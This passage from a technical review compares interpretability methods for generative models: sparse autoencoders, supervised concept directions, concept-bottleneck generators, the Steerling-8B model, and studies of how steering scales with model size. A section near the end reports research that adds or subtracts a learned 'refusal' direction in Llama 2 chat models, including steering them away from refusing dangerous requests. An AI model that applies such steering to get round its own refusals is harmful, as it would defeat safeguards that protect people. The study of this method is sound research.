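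In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success on a larger scale but with smaller models. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on two 0.6-billion-parameter diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs differed in which layer they were trained on, how they limited the number of active features, and how the activations were preprocessed.

D-Scope lets users search for items by text without giving the items written names. For each item, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the item most, each from a different picture, and averages their representations in SigLIP 2. This model places pictures and text in a shared space, so a user can type "red dress" and get the item whose patches match best. Since the best match may be an item for dresses of any colour, D-Scope can also subtract the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress"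 before searching. This resembles a relative CAV, which also removes what two concepts share.

The test used ten prompts for each of 100 target concepts, giving 1,000 cases. In each case the researchers added one item's vector within the outline of the object and used SigLIP 2 again to measure how much closer that region moved to the target description. For comparison, they generated a second picture from a prompt that specified the change, and steered with the difference between the two pictures' activations. That difference is in effect a user-defined concept direction learned from a single pair of examples.

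| Model | Gain with the plain search | Gain with subtraction | Best dictionary, share of the paired direction's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 78% |
| SANA, the slower model behind SANA-Sprint | 19.8 | 28.4 | 86% |

The gains are in thousandths of a SigLIP 2 similarity score, averaged over 15 dictionaries. One discovered item came close to a direction made for the specific edit, but did not beat it. The absolute gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best-scoring steering strength for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the items and to score the pictures. They also report no results for random directions. The benefit of subtraction is better supported, because both searches had the same advantages and the benefit appeared with every dictionary in all three models.

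Low reconstruction error was a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness. One SAE for Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97 per cent of the variance but used only about 280 of its items (1.5 per cent), so an analyst searching it for "wooden table" would have had few candidates to choose from.

### Finding what a generator leaves out

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used automatic discovery to look for concepts that are common in the training data but missing from a model's pictures. User-defined concepts could hardly have answered this question. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a dataset used to train all four generators they studied (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), and used each generator to generate a new picture for every caption.

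They then compared the real and generated pictures using an SAE with 32,000 items. They had trained it on the activations of DINOv2, a separate image-recognition model, so the study examines the generators' output and not their latent spaces. For each item *k*, they computed

δ(*k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)))

where the averages are of the item's activation. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The researchers called an item suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. If an item's average activation is 3 in real pictures and 0.5 in generated ones, δ is about 0.08 and the item counts as suppressed.

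The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, while wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. Some gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky, for example, left out pans that the other three drew. Across all the items, the δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for version 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to differ most.

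However, the thresholds depend on the scale of the activations. An item whose average falls from 1 to 0 has disappeared, but its δ is 0.27, so it does not count as suppressed. The list of blind spots is also limited to what DINOv2 can recognise, and it does not explain why a gap exists. A generator might lack the concept of a bird feeder, or it might have the concept but fail to connect it with the caption. Finding the gap gives an analyst a reason to learn a "bird feeder" direction in the generator and test which explanation is right.

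### Language models and AxBench

For language models, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs directly with simple directions learned from labelled examples. It tested 500 concepts on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published names of SAE features for these models. A larger language model wrote the examples that contained each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

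In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new texts containing the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, on how well it followed the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

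| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE item chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE item chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write text that fits it. In the row for asking a language model, detection means having a model judge the text, and steering means putting a request for the concept in the prompt.

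The difference of means did better than the SAE at both tasks, but the SAE's low detection score was due more to the names given to its features than to the features themselves. When the researchers ignored the names and used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best separated the two groups, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. The test may not require much abstraction, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

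Better selection did not improve steering. The lowest possible nonzero harmonic mean is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six scored above zero on all three ratings. The difference of means also did poorly, with at most about one in four. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's results.

Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the question in 2026 and partly reversed the earlier conclusion about steering. They named SAE items with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. An item got a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They filtered for items likely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each item separately.

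On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting items from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, had in AxBench. LoRA scored around 0.6 on that model, while SAEs scored 0.14 to 0.19. Randomly chosen items with their published names still did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, which suggests that bad names and unsuitable items caused much of the failure.

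This doesn't show that discovered directions are better than supervised ones. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from the tags that best matched an item, many of which are simple topics. Prompting also improved with the new tags and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test the difference of means on the same tags, so AxBench's comparison between that method and SAEs still stands. Their procedure also needs labelled data, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs.

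### How far can one trust a dictionary?

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learn different items. One dictionary might have a "female nurse" item where another has separate "nurse" and "woman" items. Bohacek and colleagues responded by requiring every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which they say makes the results independent of the starting values. But a stable dictionary can still divide up the activations in an unhelpful way. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs only once, so some of the differences they attribute to training choices may be due to chance.

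User-defined directions can also be unstable. Ramaswamy and colleagues got nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept from two photograph collections. For both discovered and user-defined concepts, the remedy is to repeat the procedure and keep only the results that recur.

**Split concepts.** The earlier numerical example shows why an SAE may divide a concept. Once the dictionary has a "female nurse" item, the general "nursing" item stays inactive for sentences about female nurses, because using both would increase the sparsity penalty. An analyst who looked only at the "nursing" item would conclude that nursing had no effect in the sentences where she suspected one. Chanin and colleagues call this problem feature absorption.

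She can avoid it by searching for a group of items. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of the image generator SDXL. It ranks items by how much more active they are on the object than on other objects, then keeps the smallest group, up to 64 items, that lets a classifier find the object almost as accurately as it could with the whole dictionary. Suppressing these items removed the object from 68 per cent of pictures, or from 83 per cent after a more computationally intensive search for the best strength. An older method, SAeUron, reached 94 per cent but needed about 9,000 times as much computation as the less intensive version of ESSI.

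These results show that a few dozen items can control an object. They are weaker evidence about why the object appeared, because the methods usually pushed the items below zero instead of just setting them to zero. Baker also compared only SAE-based methods. ESSI trains a classifier on the raw activations to set the strength, but Baker did not report how well that classifier's direction removes the object on its own.

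An SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly. Shabalin and colleagues report that it typically leaves 10 to 50 per cent of the variance unexplained. When researchers steer, they can add the missing part back unchanged, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, which keeps the reconstruction error from disturbing the output but leaves that part unexplained. The first-order contribution of the missing part *e* to the output is ∇*m* · *e*, and an analyst should report this number next to those of the named items. Even a very small remainder can matter, because the output may depend on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

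Heap, Lawson and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs can produce interpretable items even for transformers with random weights. An untrained transformer still gives every word its own vector, so an SAE can find an item that is active whenever "nurse" appears, although the network has learned nothing about nurses. Shabalin and colleagues concede that their naming procedure might likewise reward items that only respond to a colour in the picture.

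A clear name is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a concept. Labelled probes have the same problem, as Hewitt and Liang showed with a random baseline. In both cases, researchers can check by also running the method on a randomised copy of the network and by testing whether the feature changes the output in the expected way. A "baseball" feature found in an untrained model would fail the second test, because adding it will not make the model write about baseball.

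### Which method for which question?

Wu and colleagues point out that supervised methods need to know the concepts in advance, and that supervised and unsupervised methods can complement each other. Most of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating concept discovery and concept detection as the same task. AxBench tests how well each method detects or steers a given concept, so it cannot measure whether an SAE's dictionary contains concepts nobody had thought of.

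Labelled examples are a better choice than automatically discovered concepts when the analyst can already name and illustrate the concept. Difference of means, a simple method that uses such examples, detects concepts well and steered models somewhat better than SAE features did in AxBench. If the analyst only wants the model to write about a topic such as baseball, prompting is the better choice.

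A dictionary of automatically discovered concepts is worth using when a user does not know what to look for, as in a search for blind spots, or wants to compare thousands of concepts at once. It also helps when her labelled examples are confounded. For example, she may see from the list of active concepts that her "nursing" sentences also differ from the others in gender.

She can use both kinds of concept to explain a particular output. The SAE's contributions give her a shortlist, such as "female nurse" and "hospital" for the word "she". She can then learn separate directions for the job and the gender from labelled sentences, and run the removal test from the nursing example on each.

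## Can a generative model be trained so that its concepts are readable?

Every method so far searches a finished model for concepts. The alternative is to reserve part of the network for named concepts and train the rest to depend on it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) did this for classifiers. One layer has a unit for each concept, such as "black wings", and the network computes its answer from those units. An analyst can change one unit and see how the answer changes. A probe can detect a concept in an ordinary network, but it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

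*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) points out that these classifiers need concept labels throughout their training data and are often less accurate than ordinary ones. Generators have a further problem, because a dozen properties may be enough to identify a bird's species but don't determine every pixel in a picture of it.

### Named slots inside a generator

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, added an extra slot for everything the named concepts leave out. Their layer receives an activation *h* from the first part of the generator. For each concept, small networks use *h* to compute a vector *w*⁺ for "present", a vector *w*⁻ for "absent" and a probability *c* that the concept is present. The layer passes on the mixture

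*w* = *c* · *w*⁺ + (1 − *c*) · *w*⁻

for every concept, plus one unlabelled vector. The rest of the generator builds the picture from these vectors.

In an autoencoder, this layer is the first layer of the decoder, and in a GAN its output is the generator's input. In a diffusion model, it comes after the middle block of the U-Net, so some information bypasses it, just as some bypasses h-space.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

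*L* = *L*(task) + α*L*(concept) + β*L*(orthogonality)

The training loss has three terms. The first is the generator's usual loss. The second penalises wrong concept probabilities. It requires labelled pictures, but a GAN trained with labels on about 20 per cent of its pictures could be steered as well as one with labels on all of them. The third penalises cosine similarity between the unlabelled vector and the concept vectors. Without it, the unlabelled vector might also encode "smiling", and that information would remain when someone changed the concept vector for "smiling".

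An analyst adds a smile by setting *c* to 1. If *c* was 0.2 before, the vector moves by 0.8(*w*⁺ − *w*⁻). The difference *w*⁺ − *w*⁻ is therefore a concept direction that the network computes separately for each picture. The rate at which an output measure *m* changes with *c* is ∇*m* · (*w*⁺ − *w*⁻), which is again the concept sensitivity.

Ismail and colleagues instead treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important ones for a picture. But the probability that a concept is present doesn't measure how much the concept affects the picture. When the probability of "smiling" is 0, the generator receives the full "absent" vector, which may shape the mouth just as much as the "present" vector would.

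To test steering, researchers took 1,000 pictures that lacked a concept, switched the concept on and had a separate classifier check whether it appeared in the new pictures. In tests of eight concepts on faces, this worked 25.6 per cent of the time in the GAN and 13.8 per cent in the diffusion model. The best conventional control methods reached 9.2 and 7.2 per cent respectively. The GAN's rate was 53.7 per cent for "male" but only 8.2 per cent for "mouth open", compared with 13.5 per cent for an older method.

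Image quality hardly changed. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. It rose from 9.0 to 9.1 in StyleGAN2, a high-quality GAN, and from 9.1 to 9.3 in the diffusion model. This is good early evidence that a generator can include such a layer with little loss of image quality, but attempts to switch on a concept usually failed.

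The researchers also changed two concepts in 50 pictures from an autoencoder and judged by eye that the output matched the settings 87 per cent of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with the classifier test, in which the same kind of model succeeded 14 per cent of the time for "male" and 19 per cent for "smiling". The difference may arise because some settings already matched the picture.

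In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels of two painters, Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, in the training data. Switching on the "Thomas Kinkade" unit then produced pictures in Van Gogh's style. The mismatch helped them find the error in the data, but it also shows that a unit's name is only as reliable as the training labels.

### Adding the layer to a finished generator

Training a diffusion model with a concept layer took 240 hours on a V100, an older graphics processor. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this training time in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* by leaving a trained generator unchanged and inserting a small autoencoder between two of its layers. The encoder turns the first layer's output into scores for named concepts plus 40 unlabelled numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the output from them.

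The autoencoder learns from the generator's own pictures, which an existing classifier labels. The encoder learns to predict these labels, and the decoder learns to reproduce the original activation and picture. To make the concepts steerable, training also swaps the two scores of a random concept, for example from 2 for "smiling" and −1 for "not smiling" to −1 and 2. It then penalises the autoencoder if the classifier does not detect the change in the new picture.

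The researchers tried a second way of steering, which searches for a change of at most 0.1 to each number in the activation that makes the encoder output the desired concept. This search does not use the decoder, so they also trained an encoder on its own, which they call a concept controller. The table gives the share of pictures in which a separate classifier detected the new concept.

| Generator and pictures | Layer trained in from the start | Autoencoder, swapped scores | Autoencoder, search | Controller, search |
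|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, faces | 25.6% | 47.3% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Diffusion model, faces | 13.8% | 23.7% | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| GAN, birds | 21.3% | 20.9% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| StyleGAN2, faces | – | 40.3% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| StyleGAN2, birds | – | 10.5% | 65.1% | 44.7% |

The figures in the first column come from Ismail and colleagues' paper, because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce them with the released code.

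For StyleGAN2, training took 14 hours for the autoencoder and 6 for the controller, compared with 50 for a generator with a built-in layer. Inserting the autoencoder raised the FID from 7.66 to 9.52. With the search, the FID stayed close to the original 7.66, at 7.67 with the autoencoder and 7.65 with the controller.

The search gave the best results in every row, but it is the weakest evidence for a bottleneck. It steers with the gradient of the controller, which is a non-linear probe. The picture never has to pass through the named concepts, and the researchers do not count the controller as an interpretable model. The autoencoder routes the picture through the concepts, but its higher FID shows that it also changes the generator it is meant to explain. In the diffusion model, the autoencoder operates only at the lower noise levels, the last 40 per cent of the range, so the early steps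 that set the coarse layout run without it.

The results also depend on good labels. In StyleGAN2, swapping scores worked 40.3 per cent of the time with labels from classifiers trained on human annotations, and 20.6 per cent with labels from CLIP, which needs only the concept's name. Human raters saw the intended change in 77 per cent of pictures for "smiling" and 18 per cent for "female", which broadly confirmed the automatic scores for those two concepts. None of these tests measured side effects, so, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge, an edit that adds a smile but also changes the hair colour counts as a success.

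### Steerling, a language model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The model starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

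A model like this needs concept labels for its whole training set. The researchers had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. To check whether people would recognise the concepts, they showed annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent. On a smaller sample, annotators rated the automatically generated concept names slightly higher than names written by other people.

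Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the computation of the logits. It splits the final activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *e*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of one learned vector per named concept, *u* is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, and *e* is the remainder. Each token's logit is linear in *h*, so it is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

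The sum always equals *h*, even if the concept vectors are random, because *e* is whatever the other two parts leave out. The split is informative only if training makes the named part accurate and the remainder small.

The researchers therefore trained the model to predict each passage's labels, and often replaced its predictions with the correct labels. They also trained the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones missed, and penalised overlap between the two sets. They randomly suppressed the remainder so that the model would rely on it less.

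Even with a reliable split, the module explains only the last step of the computation. It might show that "nursing" raised the logit of "she", but not how the earlier layers computed that "nursing" was present. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

Building concepts into the model did not make them easy to steer. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never activated when their own vectors were added to the model's activations, whatever the strength. The researchers attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, so they added short training phases that included them. Across 72 concepts, the average rating for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the rating for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier version for the concept scored 0.91 for expressing it and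 1.59 for text quality.

### Does readability improve with size?

Madsen and colleagues report that their measures of interpretability improve over three orders of magnitude of computation. They trained ordinary (autoregressive) and diffusion language models, with and without the concept module, at four computing budgets per type and several sizes per budget. They then fitted a curve to each measure as a function of the computation *C*,

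measure = limit ± *A* · *C*^(−β)

and used the curves from the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's results. The measures were:

- **Concept loss:** the error in predicting a passage's labels (lower is better).
- **Independence loss:** the correlation between the named and unnamed parts (lower is better).
- **Concept contribution:** the share of the logits that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, not the remainder (higher is better).
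- **Concept alignment:** a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most match its name (higher is better).

| Measure | Predicted for Steerling | After main training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
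| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The predictions for alignment and contribution are fairly close. However, the researchers compared the predictions with the model after further training, and they had changed the method for that training partly to improve independence. A second set of curves, which treats model size and training data separately, predicted an independence loss of 0.62, less than half the final value. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling's own training and then fell.

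The concept loss is a weak measure of how well the model detects concepts, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In the researchers' evaluation, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, without reading the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

Concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it does not show how much the named ones contribute. It also adds up absolute values, so if the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the score is 9/10, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

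Part of the improvement with size may come from keeping the list of concepts fixed as the models grow. In the smallest models, the module holds about 89 per cent of the parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling. The researchers say this makes the small models' language predictions worse. It could make their concepts worse too, in which case the gains might slow once the module takes up only a small share of the parameters.

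Guide Labs built the model, chose the concepts and measures, and ran the tests itself. An outside test would need an ordinary model of each size, trained on the same data. The testers would use the same labels to learn a difference-of-means direction for each concept, then score it the same way. If these directions improved just as fast with model size, the concept module would not explain the improvement. The testers would also need human labels, a separate figure for the named concepts, and a check on whether removing a concept changes the finished text as its contribution predicts.

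### Information that gets past the names

A list of 33,732 concepts still has gaps. All but about 126 describe content, and only eight are what the researchers call alignment-relevant. An auditor looking for signs of deception might have to search the unnamed concepts, which someone has to interpret after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder.

A named unit can also carry information not covered by its name, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a "sports" unit takes the value 0.95 in texts about men and 0.99 in texts about women. A reader would interpret both values as "sports", but later computations can use the difference to infer gender. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example and note that the unit's calculated effect on the output would still be correct, although its name would be incomplete.

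Replacing the model's concept predictions with the correct labels during training discourages leakage, because the labels are only 0 or 1. But Steerling's developers phased this out during further training so that the model would learn to work without labels. A tester could put the labels back and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact values of the concept predictions carried extra information, although errors in the labels could also cause one.

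Information about a named concept can also leak into the unnamed part, so removing the concept might leave some of its effect in place. The orthogonality loss in Ismail and colleagues' image generators does not fully prevent this. For example, the vectors (*s*, 0) and (0, *s*) are perpendicular for every *s*, but *s* can be recovered from either one. Steerling's independence loss would detect this case because the two vectors vary together, but it misses non-linear relationships. If *s* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, *s* and *s*² have no correlation, although *s* completely determines *s*².

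### From 8 billion parameters to the largest models

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averages 51.6 per cent, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the concept module's effect on performance. The scaling experiments do isolate it, and Madsen and colleagues conclude from them that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with model size. That conclusion is an extrapolation for any model larger than Steerling, including frontier models, which are much larger.

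The module's share of the parameters should shrink as models grow, and the researchers estimate that it would fall below 1 per cent at frontier scale. The labelling work would grow with the training data, because every additional passage needs labels. A developer would also have to fix the list of concepts before an expensive training run, when nobody yet knows which concepts an auditor will ask about.

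Steerling's logits are sums of concept contributions because its designers built it that way. A model trained only to predict text is trained without that constraint, so none of this shows that ordinary models represent concepts the same way.

The work on frozen generators is more informative about ordinary models. The encoders agreed with a separate classifier on 72 to 90 per cent of concept labels, so the generators' activations contain much of the information about these concepts. But the encoders are four-layer non-linear networks, so their accuracy does not show that each concept has a single direction. As with any probe, it also does not show that the generator uses the concept.

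## Do findings from small models hold for larger ones?

A result from a small experiment can fail to carry over to a frontier model for four reasons. The model may have had few parameters, narrow training data or a different architecture, and the researchers may have used few examples of each concept. The experiment on the autoencoder for 3D car shapes differed from frontier-model work in all four ways, so we can't tell from it which ones matter. Most of the studies below compare models by parameter count, but few keep the other three factors fixed.

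### Seventeen models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 open models from five families. For a concept such as "Paris", they learned a difference-of-means direction from a few sentences that name or describe the city and ten neutral sentences. They then added this direction to the residual stream on neutral prompts and measured how much more likely words linked to Paris became than words linked to a control concept, Tokyo.

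They first took several common shortcuts. They left each direction at its original length, multiplied it by the same number in every model, added it at a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target word's first token. In five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

But the same multiplier does not give the same push. The length of the direction ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the activation, with no consistent relation to model size. The researchers therefore scaled the push to the activation:

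*h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*v*

Here *v* has length 1, so *c* = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the activation. They also stopped fixing the layer and strength in advance. Instead, they divided 24 concepts into four groups, chose the best layer and strength on three groups, measured the effect on the fourth, and rotated the groups. The best layer for every Qwen3 model was about 80 per cent of the way through the model.

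The table compares this with an arbitrary choice, a layer two thirds of the way through the model and *c* = 1, tested on eight concepts. A concept passes if its direction makes its words more likely relative to the control's words, the control's direction does the opposite, and random directions do neither. The last column gives the average change in log-odds.

| Qwen3 model | Passed, arbitrary choice | Passed, held-out choice | Effect, held-out choice |
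|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The shortcuts made steering seem to improve with model size, and the arbitrary layer and strength made it seem to get worse. When the layer and strength were chosen on held-out data, the effect was significantly above zero in every model and showed no significant trend with size.

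### How large a rise is still possible?

The fitted slope was +0.31 for each doubling of the parameter count, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73. At the upper limit, the effect would rise by a third, from about 10 to 13.5, between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (about 4.5 doublings). Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

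The real uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests. The interval comes from resampling the concepts, so it shows how the slope might change with other concepts but not with other models. The effect differs far more between neighbouring models than the trend predicts, falling from 17.2 at 1.7 billion parameters to 6.9 at 4 billion. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3, which is consistent with either a large rise or a large fall in the effect as models grow.

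The researchers also claim that correcting any one of the shortcuts removes the apparent growth. When they kept the unscaled push and the fixed layer but measured log-odds, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. The interval barely includes zero, so this result is weak evidence that the growth disappeared.

Steering also had a significant effect in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B and 4.5 to 7.1 in the other four. Llama-3.1-70B scored 4.5, compared with 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-32B scored 4.9, compared with 13.1 for the 14B model. These drops could reflect a real decline in larger models, but they could also arise because the researchers searched fewer layers and steering strengths for the large models and left out the weakest strength they had tried on the small ones. Repeating the coarser search on the small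 models would test whether the search caused the drops.

The log-odds also don't measure whether the text stays readable. In one example, with a push of 0.2 times the activation's length, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a fluent story that included the Eiffel Tower, but at 0.35 it repeated "Parisian" over and over. Every push in the main tests of the large models was at least 0.5. The audit is good evidence that a concept direction can make related words more likely in a 70-billion-parameter model, but not that it can do so while keeping the text readable.

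### Differences between families

Model family mattered more than size in this audit. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an effect of 29.4, over four times that of Qwen3-4B. Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect ranged from 7.0 in Ministral to 21.0 in Gemma. Families differ in training data and architecture, and only some of the models had received instruction training, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

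Steering vectors of equal length can have different effects in different model families. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for the intended task with vectors of the same length for other purposes. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and the four others had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. An analyst who tested only the intended vector would have concluded that both models responded to the task it represented.

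Reading information from the activations gave more consistent results. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on all 17 models to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities. The probes explained 43 to 68 per cent of the variance for cities left out of training, and they did about as well on the smallest model as on the largest.

The results of two experiments on single neurons depended more on the method. Every model had neurons that tracked the size of a number, but how the researchers selected these neurons determined whether their response rose steadily or peaked at a particular number. Removing neurons associated with Chinese harmed the models' Chinese more than their English in all 17 models, while the reverse test for English gave a significant result in only five. When the researchers ranked the neurons differently and tested nine models, the test for each language gave a significant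 result in seven.

### More steerable concepts, or more correct answers?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that the number of steerable concepts grows with model size in Pythia, a series of language models all trained on the same text. Because they share training text, comparing Pythia models is a better way to isolate the effect of parameter count than comparing models from different families.

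The study introduces the Linear Accessibility Profile, which estimates, without steering the model, whether a concept is steerable. It computes the logits directly from the activation at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. A concept's accessibility at that layer is the percentage of its prompts for which the correct next word has the highest logit. The study counts a concept as steerable if its accessibility exceeds 10 per cent at any layer. It also measures actual steering, as the increase in the probability of a target word.

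| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable | Average peak accessibility | Average increase from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 7.5% | 3.8 points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 8.7% | 2.2 points |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 11.1% | 3.0 points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 11.8% | 3.7 points |

The number of steerable concepts stops rising at 2.8 billion parameters. The measured effect of steering stops rising much earlier, at 410 million parameters, where it is already more than three times as large as in the smallest model.

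The early rise in accessibility may occur because larger models usually know more answers, rather than because they represent concepts differently. Accessibility depends on the model knowing the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 47 to 95 per cent on prompts the model answered correctly and 0 to 17 per cent on the others. A model that knew more answers would therefore have more concepts above the 10 per cent threshold, even if nothing else changed.

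### A study in which steering weakened

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend. They learned a "refusal" direction in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time while the model chose between refusing a dangerous request and complying. For the largest effect at any layer, they fitted the curve

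*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42*x*)

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models.

A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually fit three points exactly, so the good fit is no evidence that steering weakens exponentially. The study also covers only one behaviour. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the effect of steering, but they did not test this explanation.

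### Can the methods explain the disagreement?

The three studies made different choices about almost everything that affects the size of a steering effect.

| | Wu and colleagues, held-out choice | *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Pythia | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the push | Fraction of the activation's length | Unscaled difference of means | Average length of the example differences |
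| Layer | Chosen on other concepts | Best layer for each concept | Best layer for each model |
| Output | Log-odds of two sets of words | Probability of one word | Probability of the refusing answer |
| Reported trend with size | None detected | Rise, then plateau | Fall |

The choice of output measure alone could make the effect of steering appear to rise or fall with model size. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer at every size. An answer that starts at 50 per cent then becomes 23 points more likely, but one that starts at 90 per cent gains only 6 points. If the larger Llama 2 chat models already refused more of the requests before steering, the same effect would look weaker in them. An answer that starts at 90 per cent also has more room to fall than to rise, and subtracting 1 from its log-odds lowers its probability by 13 points. Ali and colleagues also found that steering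 away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, which fits this explanation.

In the Pythia models, the distortion could be in the opposite direction. A very small model may give the target word a probability of 0.1 per cent because it hasn't learned what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises that probability by less than 0.2 points. In a larger model that starts at 10 per cent, the same change raises it by 13 points.

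The length of the push could also contribute to the decline. Neither Ali and colleagues nor the Pythia experiment scaled it to the activation, so the push may have become relatively stronger or weaker in larger models. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Ali and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best result. This would favour larger models, since having more layers gives them more chances to get a high result by luck.

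These differences could explain the disagreement. To find out whether they do, someone would have to repeat the Llama 2 and Pythia experiments with scaled pushes and log-odds. Until then, neither trend is strong evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

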